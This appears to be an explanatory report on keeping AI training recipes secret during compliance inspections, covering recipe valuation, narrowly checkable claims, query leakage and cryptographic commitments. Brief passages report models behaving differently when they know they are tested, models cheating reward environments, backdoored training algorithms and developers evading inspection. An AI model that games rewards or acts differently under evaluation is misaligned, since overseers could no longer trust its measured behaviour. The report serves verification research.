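# Protecting Proprietary Training Recipes During Compliance Inspection

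## What a training recipe contains and why inspecting it exposes secrets

A training recipe is the full set of choices that produce an AI model: the data mixture, the network architecture, the hyperparameters (numerical settings such as the learning rate), the order of the training stages, and the tasks and rewards of the later stages. Developers guard much of it as a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because outsiders do not generally know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. In a compliance inspection, someone outside the developer checks whether training followed a law, licence, contract or treaty. If the rule limits how developers train models, and not only what the models may do afterwards, the inspector has to learn something about the recipe.

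Inspections of this kind are mostly still proposals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty under which authorities would approve and monitor training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and inspectors would check that those runs use only approved methods. They count the leak of sensitive information through verification among the costs of their plan. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies, with the company keeping a right to redact proprietary material, as reported by Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

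### How developers train a language model

Training starts with pretraining. The developer feeds the network a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). In supervised fine-tuning, which comes next, the developer supplies prompts with good responses and trains the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

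*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a current recipe in unusual detail. Xiaomi trained the larger of two models, with about a trillion parameters, on 30 trillion tokens, and the smaller one on 48 trillion. It then added a "mid-training" stage whose data included recordings of agents working on coding, research and visual tasks. At this stage, it also changed the optimizer, the algorithm that turns errors into parameter updates, for much of the network, because early experiments had shown that the old one became less efficient as batches grew. Xiaomi then did a short round of fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning, which cost $2.6 million for the larger model.

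Other developers repeat stages. The handbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the published recipe of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, as a small round of fine-tuning, a large round of reinforcement learning, a second round of fine-tuning on the model's own best outputs, and then reinforcement learning again.

The developer makes different choices at each stage of training. In pretraining, it chooses the data sources, their proportions, the filters and the architecture. In fine-tuning, it chooses the examples, who or what writes them, and how many times to train on them. Reinforcement learning requires a set of tasks, a scoring method, and a list of settings that can be very short. To train versions of the open Olmo 3 model, *WildTrace* (2026) used a learning rate of 0.00008 for two passes of fine-tuning, then 0.000001 for 450 steps of reinforcement learning with eight attempts per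 prompt. An inspector could memorize numbers like these, which is one reason why confiscating phones at the door is not enough to keep a recipe secret.

### Single answers and multi-step tasks

Reinforcement learning comes in two forms that a regulator might want to treat differently. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, set out the contrast formally. In single-answer reinforcement learning an episode begins with one prompt, the model emits one response *a*, a grader returns one score *r(a)*, and the episode ends. Training adjusts the parameters θ to maximise the expected score:

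J(θ) = E[ r(a) ]

Agentic reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing multi-step tasks in which it acts through tools or in an environment. At step *t* the model receives an observation of the state *sₜ* and chooses an action *aₜ*, which may be text or a tool call. The environment then moves to a new state that depends on both, and the cycle repeats. The quantity to maximise is now a sum over the whole episode, with a factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

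J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

A rollout is one attempt at a task, from first input to final reward. Many researchers use group-based algorithms. These sample several rollouts for each task and learn from the differences between their rewards (*SENTINEL*, 2026). If every rollout for a task gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that task. Each of Xiaomi's training steps used 1,568 tasks with 16 rollouts per task, or about 25,000 rollouts in total, and a single rollout was 110,000 to 150,000 tokens long.

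The two forms can be very similar in coding tasks. In the single-answer version, the model receives a description of a function and writes it, and the grader runs tests on the result. In the agentic version, the model searches a repository, edits files, runs the tests, sees what failed and tries again before receiving any reward. Both versions involve running code, but only the agentic version lets the model see the outcome and act on it within the episode. Researchers also disagree on the vocabulary. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes some of them for calling a single query with tools "multi-turn". A rule against "multi-turn training" would therefore be ambiguous, and a rule about rewards on episodes that contain tool calls would be easier to apply.

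### Why testing the finished model is not enough

Suppose a law permits AI tools, which respond to requests, but forbids training a model by agentic reinforcement learning. Inspection would be much simpler for everyone if the inspector could test the finished model without examining the recipe.

A model can acquire the same skill in several ways. Xiaomi's models learned from recordings of agents before any reinforcement learning began, and Xiaomi also produced a much smaller model by distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. A model that handles tools well may therefore never have received a reward for doing so, which means its skill alone doesn't prove a violation.

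Weak performance also doesn't show that a developer followed the rules. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after agentic training. When they put both versions of a 4-billion-parameter model in the same situation and scored only the next step, the trained version did better in 46.8% of situations on a coding benchmark and 42.8% on a simple navigation game. When the researchers first inserted a mistake, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. The trained version's advantage also grew with the number of turns allowed, and on some tasks it vanished or reversed when there were few turns. A short test can therefore miss the effect of the training entirely, and an inspector may not have the untrained version for comparison, as Zhu and colleagues did.

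Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) concludes that, as models become more aware of being tested, their measured performance can show a need for further investigation but cannot be conclusive. Krywko describes an experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, in which leading models behaved differently depending on the identity the tester presented. The effects were small on average but harder to spot in newer models, whose visible reasoning no longer mentioned the tester.

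*Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) proves a related result about differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much a model can reveal about any one record in its training data. An auditor who can only query a released model cannot verify that the training algorithm provided this guarantee, because the trainer could have hidden a backdoor in the algorithm. The auditor has to deal with the trainer and examine steps of the training. The result does not carry over directly to claims about agentic training, but an inspector checking those claims would need the same access.

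Even someone who had the complete model would still not know exactly how it was trained. *Training Witnesses* (2026) sorts releases by what they disclose. API access lets outsiders use the model over a paid remote connection. Open weights add the parameters and architecture, but only open training discloses the training data, procedure and hyperparameters.

Finally, it is hard to prove that something was not done. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can show it has a capability by demonstrating it, but may have to hand over a great deal of varied evidence to show that it lacks one. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) separate checking that declared uses of computing power comply with the rules from checking that there are no undeclared uses. For both checks, the inspector turns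 to the developer's records.

### The useful records are the sensitive ones

The records that would reveal forbidden training most directly are the code that computes rewards, the environments in which the model acts, the rollouts, and the computing cluster's job records for each run.

Even routine job records can reveal how to configure a training run. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), an open project, published the kind of information they hold. Its settings specify the agent program, give each attempt an isolated machine with one virtual processor and about two gigabytes of memory, limit the agent to 1,800 seconds and the verifier to 120, and run 280 attempts at once. An inspector would quickly see from these settings that the run was agentic, but a competitor would also learn how to configure such a run, including which failures to ignore and which to punish with a reward of zero. The project's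 list of exact code versions would save the competitor more work.

Exposing environments is worse, because anyone who copies them skips the work of repairing them. Xiaomi had a coding agent attempt each coding task four times so that a second agent could look for faulty tests. Xiaomi also ran a "hack agent" against the environments to find ways of earning rewards by cheating. The hack agent kept finding new ones, and Xiaomi went through several rounds of repair. Rollouts reveal which tasks are worth training on, because a log of thousands of scored attempts shows which tasks are neither too easy nor too hard for a model of a given strength.

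AI companies differ in how much they keep secret. Xiaomi released some of its environments and its training framework. In its public documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI names broad sources of data (the public internet, partners, users and human trainers) and says it trains its reasoning models by reinforcement learning, but it doesn't give the kind of detail that Xiaomi does.

This conflict has arisen before in arms control. Harack and colleagues argue that the Biological Weapons Convention lacks a formal verification protocol partly because effective checks would have required collecting information on the civilian biotechnology industry, possibly including trade secrets. In their analysis, the severity of the conflict depends on how sensitive the information is, how much of it goes beyond the question at issue, and how much the other side's intelligence services already know. Of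 these, the designer of an inspection has the most control over how much irrelevant information the inspector sees.

### Three different harms

A leak from an inspection can do three kinds of damage, each requiring different protection.

The developer may lose its competitive advantage, a commercial loss that a court can value in money. A rival that learns which data mixture worked, or obtains a set of tested environments, skips the experiments that the developer paid for. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that adding environments improved results faster than adding tasks or individual rollouts in all 21 settings it measured, so environments are a likely target.

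A hostile state or a criminal group may gain a capability from stolen training environments. Some of Xiaomi's environments reward a model for constructing an input that triggers a specific known software vulnerability, which the company describes as a foundational skill for attacking systems. Someone who stole such environments could use them to train any model with downloadable weights, and paying damages afterwards would not remove the capability. Scher lists algorithmic secrets and high-quality environments among the things governments might want to stop from spreading, and notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to secure.

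A developer can also evade inspection if it learns which files inspectors sample, or what an innocent set of job records looks like, and arranges its own records to match. Scher acknowledges that research on verification could guide evaders, but judges the added risk from his own paper to be very small. Evasion harms the inspecting authority and everyone who relies on it. The inspected developer loses little and has no strong reason to guard against it, so an inspection designed only around the developer's worries would probably neglect it.

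### A developer with something to prove

A fictional developer sells a coding assistant under the law described above. It declares that it trained the assistant with pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and single-answer reinforcement learning, and that it gave no reward on any episode containing a tool call. This is its declared recipe, the part of the recipe that it states to an inspector and is accountable for. We assume for now that the declaration is true.

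Some things it would show willingly:

- the finished assistant, through an API
- the names and order of the training stages, and the total computing power
- a general description of its data
- written answers to an inspector's questions, signed by a senior employee

Developers already offer outsiders access of roughly this kind. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI gave it access to GPT-5.6 Sol and the model's raw reasoning, a setup guide, and updated answers to a questionnaire for its June 2026 evaluation. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published post. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's written replies to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements of an earlier model, GPT-5, were not misleading. But Sato explained on METR's behalf that the published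 report on GPT-5 left out further details of the checklist and its exact wording, so readers had to take part of that assurance on trust.

The fictional developer would resist showing these:

- the exact data mixture and the filters behind it
- the reward code and the stock of programming tasks with their tests
- complete rollouts
- job records and hyperparameters
- the code repository, with its history of experiments that failed

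The material on the first list cannot establish the developer's claim. The developer's grader runs the assistant's programs in isolated machines, so even a summary of its job records would look much like one from agentic training. To clear an honest developer, a person or an automated check has to examine its most sensitive records, the reward code or the rollouts, and confirm that the model never received a tool's output before its reward.

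There are three ways to carry out that examination. A person whom both sides trust can read the records under conditions that limit what they can take away. A program that both sides have vetted can process the records inside sealed hardware, known as a secure enclave, and release only its finding. Or the developer can supply a cryptographic proof that its records satisfy the rule, which the inspector can check without seeing the records.

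## Estimating what each recipe detail is worth to a competitor

A developer facing inspection has an incentive to call its whole recipe secret, because it loses little by overclaiming. An inspector who accepts the claim can check almost nothing. The two sides therefore need a rough grade for each detail. Three questions help set it: how much a competitor would save by learning the detail, how soon the competitor would have learned it anyway, and whether the inspector can reach a verdict without it.

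One calculation can combine the first two questions. Suppose a rival spends $10 million a month on training. A leaked detail would let it get the same results with 5% less compute (computing power), and it would have found the detail by itself after four months. The leak saves the rival 4 × $10 million × 0.05, or $2 million, plus the cost of the experiments it no longer has to run. These numbers are invented, and outsiders rarely have real ones. The calculation is still useful because it separates the size of an improvement from how long rivals would go without it. A small improvement that rivals would miss for two years can be worth more than a large one that everyone will know about next month.

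The answer to the third question depends on the rule. For example, an inspector checking whether a model was ever rewarded on an episode with a tool call does not need the learning rate.

### How much of AI progress comes from methods

Training secrets are worth more to a competitor when progress depends on more than bigger computers, and Anthropic published evidence in December 2026 that it does. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, released its curve of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with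 OpenAI's* (2026).

Some of Kaplan's figures suggest that reinforcement learning in particular made models more capable. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. The scores came from different test configurations, so small gaps may mean little. Still, a rival that had copied only Anthropic's pretraining would have missed whatever improved the Sonnet models.

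Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast methods improve. They combined results from 38 benchmarks (standard tests) to give each of 179 models a single capability score *C*, then related the score to the training compute *F*:

C = k log F + b

Here *k* is the capability that extra compute buys, and *b* is the quality of the recipe, with algorithms and data counted together. To estimate *k*, the researchers took three families of Llama models, from the company Meta, because each family used one recipe at several sizes. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

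exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimates are very uncertain, ranging across the three families from no improvement to a factor of 50 a year. When Ho and colleagues looked at the best recipes at each date rather than the most capable models, the central estimate rose to a factor of nine. They also assumed that a better recipe saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which may well be wrong.

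Other studies suggest slower progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of public recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 over the six years, and better architectures, optimizers and settings cut it by 3.7. Multiplied together, those gains come to less than a factor of two a year. The experiment left out reinforcement learning and anything companies had kept secret, so it probably understates what the leading developers achieved. It also found that the two kinds of gain were mostly independent, so a thief could benefit from a stolen data pipeline without stealing the architecture.

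*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) comes closest to measuring the value of secrecy. It attributes the differences in score among 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to compute, release date, developer and a remainder specific to each model. Among the very best models, compute explained 80–90% of performance. The developer explained 14–18% of the differences across all models, and among smaller models some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others.

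This seems to contradict Kaplan, but Mertens and colleagues' data end in March 2025, and their compute formula, which multiplies a model's parameters by its training tokens, does not count reinforcement learning separately. They also define a developer's advantage broadly enough to include "engineering excellence", which an inspector could not take. Their results suggest that stolen methods would help a company building small, cheap models more than one trying to build the world's best model. The fictional developer's coding assistant may compete largely on price, so the developer has reason to take leaks seriously.

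### What a few months' lead is worth

Ho and colleagues' central estimate makes it possible to convert a lead in time into a lead in compute. If methods improve sixfold a year, a developer whose methods are *m* months ahead can match a rival's model with less compute by a factor of

6^(m/12)

If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of 6 a year, a three-month lead is worth a factor of 6^0.25, or about 1.6, in compute, and a six-month lead is worth 6^0.5, or about 2.4. Anthropic told Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, as quoted by Simon Willison (2025). If such a run costs $30 million, a rival three months behind would pay about $47 million for the same result, and a rival six months behind would pay about $73 million. At the top of Ho and colleagues' range, a factor of 50 a year, a three-month lead would be worth a factor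 of 2.7 in compute, while at the bottom it would be worth nothing.

These figures are an upper limit on the value of any single leaked detail, because the lead consists of every improvement in data and algorithms that the rival lacks. If ten equal and independent improvements made up a three-month lead, each would be worth only about 5% (the tenth root of 1.6). The rival may also have its own solution to the same problem, in which case the leak adds little.

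A recipe detail's value also depends on the scale at which a competitor trains. Davidson explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that many innovations help little, or even do harm, in small training runs and become valuable only in large ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a change of architecture saves 10% at 10²⁰ operations and makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A small company that stole such a secret would gain almost nothing.

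The ceiling can be too low because *m* measures a net lead. Two companies that are level overall may each have a technique that the other lacks, and a leak from either would then be worth more than the formula gives.

### Why secrets may be worth less than developers say

Sceptics can point out that other developers publish much of what closed developers guard. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives OLMo, SmolLM and Marin as examples of models released with their training data and code. The online post *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists techniques anyone can use, including an optimizer that kept training stable over 15.5 trillion tokens, a reinforcement learning algorithm that needs no second "critic" model, and a four-stage order for post-training. The post credits one item on the list, the Muon optimizer, with roughly doubling efficiency. At an efficiency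 growth rate of sixfold a year, that doubling is worth nearly five months of lead.

Others can reproduce a published idea very quickly. DeepSeek released R1 and a paper on its training in January 2025. Within a week, Jiayi Pan and colleagues in Berkeley had reproduced its central effect, in which a model learns to check its own work through reinforcement learning. They did this with a small model on a number puzzle for about $30, and the result was far from a copy of R1. DeepSeek had kept back its training data and code, and Hugging Face started a separate project to rebuild them. Replacing the data took much longer than reproducing the idea.

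Competitors also rediscover unpublished methods. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024 and kept the method secret. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts 130 days from the first proprietary model at R1's level to the release of the open-weight R1. Other major open-weight models arrived 64 to 175 days after the proprietary models they matched. The best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites a similar figure of about four months from the research organisation Epoch AI. At sixfold a year, a lag of three to four months corresponds to a factor of 1.6 to 1.8 in compute.

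The lag is an imperfect guide to how long a secret lasts. A developer can match a rival's scores through distillation without learning the rival's recipe, and OpenAI said in 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before release, its lead over Kimi is six months rather than three. The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against measuring all generations of models with one set of benchmarks. They think nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can handle many of the coding and agentic tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue.

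Employees take knowledge with them, too. California, where several of the leading companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar an employee from joining a competitor. Departing researchers may not take files or disclose secrets, but they still remember which approach worked. A developer that loses several researchers a year to rivals already leaks some of its recipe this way. An inspection adds to that leak, and how much depends partly on where inspectors may work afterwards.

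A competitor also needs computers and skilled people to use a stolen recipe. Computers may be the smaller obstacle, since Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's total. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer backslashN (2026) points out that Anthropic's figure of 10²⁶ operations includes reinforcement learning, and worries that unmonitored computing clusters could soon use advanced algorithms.

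Skill is harder to obtain. After allowing for compute, release date and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Some of that spread must come from models being built for different purposes. Still, even a company's own teams apparently cannot always turn its secrets into an efficient model, and a thief with a few pages of notes would probably do worse.

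### What companies and prosecutors have called valuable

Two American court cases show which secrets their owners thought worth going to court over. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired xAI staff to obtain trade secrets, including source code and methods for getting data centres running quickly. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on 15 June 2026. xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, to misappropriate secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* adds that the judge did not allow xAI to amend its complaint again. The ruling depended on what OpenAI had done, so it is little evidence of whether the secrets were valuable.

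In the second case, prosecutors said that Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer. Ding told potential investors that he could build such a machine by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

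A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and trade secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions and upheld the trade secret convictions. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and in October the US government sanctioned five entities linked to him.

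Both cases concern code and infrastructure, not data mixtures or learning rates. This doesn't prove that infrastructure is the most valuable part of a recipe, because the cases that reach court are a biased sample. Someone who memorizes a number, unlike someone who copies thousands of pages, leaves no record for a prosecutor to show a jury. Court cases are also slow. Nearly three years passed between Ding's last copying and the verdict, and many details of a training recipe would have been out of date by then.

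### A grade for each detail

The table applies the three questions to eight kinds of detail. The last column is about the fictional developer's claim that it gave no reward on any episode containing a tool call. Nobody has measured shelf lives directly, so the grades are judgements. A developer with an unusual recipe could reasonably dispute some of them.

| Detail | Value to a competitor | Likely shelf life | Does the inspector need it? |
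|---|---|---|---|
| Data mixture | High, especially the filters and the cleaned data | A year or more for the data, months for exact proportions | No |
| Architecture | Low if it follows published designs, high if it is new | Months | No |
| Hyperparameters | Low | Months, and often tied to one model | Only the limit on turns per episode |
| Reward design | High | Months to a year | Yes, the code that assigns rewards |
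| Environments | High | Until models master the tasks, perhaps a year or more | Yes, a sample and all tool connections |
| Infrastructure code | High for rivals with large clusters, low for others | Years, if someone maintains it | Only the part that connects the model to tools |
| Compute totals | Low | Months | Yes, to check that no run is missing |
| Failed experiments | Medium | Months | The list of runs, but not the lessons drawn from them |

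Developers argue that methods now drive progress and that a competitor can copy in a day what took months to find. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting information that "could accelerate other AI developers" from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The argument is strongest for environments, reward design and data.

Stolen environments would save a thief all the repair work Xiaomi did, and they keep their value until models solve every task. Reward design is partly public, because everyone knows that a coding model can earn rewards by passing tests. The secret part is the checks that stop a model from passing the tests by cheating.

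Companies that release their weights seem to agree with the closed developers that data recipes are worth keeping secret. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI calls for. Fear of copyright claims may explain some of this. Patel and Han also suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have capacity to spare for mediocre text, so their twelvefold gain from data may not carry over to the largest systems.

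The sceptics are mostly right that architecture and hyperparameters are worth little to a competitor. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can read its architecture, and competitors have published most of the main ideas. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that developers' hyperparameters have always been close to the best available, with one exception. Until 2022 the field followed a faulty rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. A developer that noticed the error early would have had a very valuable secret, short enough to write on one line. Such secrets are rare, though, and a developer that believes it has one can ask for special treatment of that item without shielding every setting it uses.

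Compute totals are the clearest case for the sceptics. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that companies usually keep these totals secret for competitive reasons and that publishing Anthropic's had a downside, but thought the subject too important to keep secret. Anthropic has continued operating since the figures became public, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also covers how the company divides its compute among different uses. A competitor that used ten times as much compute on a similar model would learn from the total that better methods exist, but not what they are.

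The division between the two sides is less clear for infrastructure code. Patel and Han argue that much model research has made larger training runs possible by preventing instability and memory shortages. Code that does this is worth a great deal to a company with a hundred thousand chips and very little to a company with a hundred. Xiaomi published its training framework, which suggests that the company did not consider the framework its main advantage.

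Failed experiments are the hardest details to value. Researchers seldom publish them, so a competitor may repeat the same failure, and a single remark such as "that stopped working above a certain size" can save weeks. But a method that failed on one architecture may work on the next, in which case the lesson would mislead whoever stole it. An inspector needs to know that the failed runs took place, because a developer could hide a forbidden run by labelling it a failure, but doesn't need to know what the developer learned from them.

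Based on these grades, the fictional developer can hand over its compute totals and list of runs with little risk, and keep its learning rates and network design out of the inspection. The reward code and programming tasks are harder to protect because they are valuable and the inspector has to examine at least some of them. Nobody can memorize thousands of tasks with their tests, but an inspector who reads the reward code will probably find one or two ideas short enough to remember, such as a check that finally stopped the model from cheating.

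## Turning a rule into narrow claims that can be checked

An inspector who opens the fictional developer's reward code to answer one question also sees everything else in it. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) call this the bundling problem in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. In one of their examples, someone who only needs to prove their age at a door shows their whole driver's licence, because a birth date cut out of the card would not be accepted as proof. Once the inspector has seen the extra information, the developer can no longer control its use. If a trusted third party looks instead, the developer has to worry about a new outsider who knows even more.

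Structured transparency means designing an information flow so that a chosen party learns a chosen fact and as little else as possible. For example, a bomb-sniffing dog can show whether a bag is safe without anyone seeing what is inside. Trask and colleagues divide this design task into five parts, and the table shows how each applies to the developer's claim about tool calls.

| Part | What it means | In this inspection |
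|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Someone can process information without seeing it | A program searches the rollouts, and no inspector reads them |
| Output privacy | The recipient cannot work back from the result to the inputs | The program releases "pass" or "fail", without task names or counts |
| Input verification | The information comes from the right source | The rollouts are the ones that trained the assistant, not a tidied copy |
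| Output verification | The processing ran correctly | The agreed program ran, unaltered, on every rollout |
| Flow governance | No party can change the arrangement alone | Neither side can add a question or keep a copy without the other's consent |

Privacy and verification conflict. A bare "pass" reveals almost nothing, but the inspector has no reason to believe it unless something ties it to the real training run. In an ordinary audit, the inspector would check this by looking at the records.

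### From the rule to a claim

Lawyers could disagree about what "no agentic reinforcement learning" means, so a program can check the rule only if it is restated as a condition that is either true or false of each record.

A good starting claim is the developer's own statement that no rewarded episode contains a tool call. A "pass" on this claim reveals nothing new, since the developer has already declared it. The log of rollouts with their rewards would settle whether the claim is true, and some developers already search such logs for their own purposes. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a technical report on reinforcement learning, describes audits that extracted one record per session, with every tool result and its reward, every error and the reason the session ended. The team ran an audit every one to three days, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions, and looked among other things for sessions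 that broke conditions meant to hold across the whole run. An inspector could search for tool calls the same way.

The claim's weakness is the term "tool call". The model could write a command as ordinary text, and the environment could run it and paste the output into the next message, yet the log would show no tool calls. Under a better definition, a tool call occurs whenever text that the model did not write enters the episode after the model has begun its answer. The developer's grader may still run the finished program on an isolated machine, because the model never sees the result.

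"Rewarded" also needs a careful definition. A developer could let its model attempt tasks with tools, score the attempts, and fine-tune on only the successful ones. The training algorithm would receive no reward, but the scores would still determine what the model learned from. The claim should therefore cover every episode whose score affected whether, or how strongly, the model trained on it.

A second claim is that no rewarded episode exceeds a stated number of model turns, which for this developer is one. Making the claim reveals the limit, which matters little when it is one but could give a competitor a useful hint if it were forty. Inspectors could verify this from the turn counts in the rollout log, but not from the configuration file, which shows only what the developer intended. The claim misses systems that pause the model in the middle of an answer, insert search results and let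 it continue within the same turn. The improved definition of a tool call covers those systems, and it also covers any episode with two turns, since something must come between them. The turn limit is still worth having because a program can check it from a column of numbers without opening any text.

Both claims miss a developer that cuts a ten-step task into ten one-turn episodes, where each episode starts with the output of the previous step and all ten receive the reward for the final result. The inspector can add a third claim, that every prompt came from a task list fixed before the run began. Comparing the task list with the rollouts would show whether this is true. However, an honest developer that writes new tasks during training to match the model's progress would fail this check. The claim also misses tool output that the developer recorded earlier and put into the list.

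None of the three claims covers imitation. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for office work, counts supervised demonstrations separately from reinforcement learning trajectories. A developer could fine-tune on thousands of demonstrations by another company's agent and still truthfully make all three claims. The fictional law permits this, so legislators who wanted to keep the skill itself out of the model would need a different rule.

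### How yes-or-no answers leak

Baker and colleagues suggest that a compliance test could release as little as a single yes or no. They warn that an output of a few kilobytes could leak an algorithm or a small amount of data. But an inspector who is allowed to keep asking can learn a great deal even from yes-or-no answers.

Suppose the developer wants to hide how many tasks it uses in each training step, and the inspector knows only that the number is between 1 and 1,024. The inspector asks whether it is above 512, and the developer says no, which leaves 512 candidates. The inspector then asks whether it is above 256, and the developer says yes, which leaves 256. Two more questions, whether it is above 384 (yes) and whether it is above 448 (no), narrow the range to 385 through 448. Each answer halves the candidates, and because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, the tenth answer leaves exactly one. In general,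 *k* yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2ᵏ possibilities, so twenty could identify one value in a million. This can happen even if the inspector means no harm, because each follow-up question may look reasonable when it is asked.

The attack works because each question depends on the previous answer. If both sides fix ten thresholds in advance, the answers can only place the number in one of eleven bands, which leaves about 93 candidates if the thresholds are evenly spaced. The developer still has to read the list of questions carefully, because ten fixed questions about the number's binary digits ("is the third digit a one?") would reveal it completely.

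When the inspector needs only a rough size, a coarse band such as "up to 64", "65 to 512" or "above 512" is often enough, provided the boundaries stay the same at every inspection. If next year's boundaries are 100 and 400, the two answers together can narrow the range. Any limit on the number of questions also has to apply across all inspections and all inspectors, because two inspectors with five questions each can pool their answers.

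Fixing the questions in advance creates a problem for the inspector, because a party that knows the detailed content of a test can prepare computations that pass it while defeating its purpose (Harack, 2026, *AI Verification*). This matters most for tests of a model's behaviour. For the claims about rollouts, a developer that knows every question can still pass only by complying or by falsifying the records. The inspector can therefore publish the questions and keep secret which records it will open, provided the developer cannot change the records once it learns the selection.

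### Fixing the records without revealing them

A commitment is a short cryptographic value that ties its maker to the exact contents of a file without revealing them. It is usually made with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a value that is typically 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, or to recover a file from its hash unless the file is easy to guess.

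Hashing alone doesn't protect a file whose contents are easy to guess. Suppose a developer commits to its learning rate by handing over a hash of it, and a competitor obtains the hash. If the true rate is among 1,000 that the competitor considers plausible, the competitor can hash all 1,000 on a laptop in less than a second and find the match.

The remedy is a salt, a long random number that the developer generates and hashes together with the record:

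c = H(salt ‖ record)

The sign ‖ means that one is written after the other. With a 256-bit salt, the competitor would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ salts for each of the 1,000 values, which is impossible in practice. To open the commitment, the developer reveals the record and the salt, and the inspector recomputes the hash. The developer cannot pick a different salt afterwards to make a different record fit, because that would require two inputs with the same hash. Each record needs its own salt, because if they shared one, opening a single record would expose the others to guessing.

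A reinforcement learning run can produce a million rollouts, and a Merkle tree combines their hashes into one value. With four rollouts it works like this:

1. The developer salts and hashes each rollout, which gives h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair: h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄).
3. It hashes those two together to get the root, H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄). A larger tree needs more rounds.
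4. It gives the inspector the root and the number of rollouts.
5. When the inspector asks for the third rollout, the developer hands over that rollout and its salt, together with h₄ and h₁₂.
6. The inspector computes h₃, then h₃₄, then the root, and compares the result with the root from step 4.

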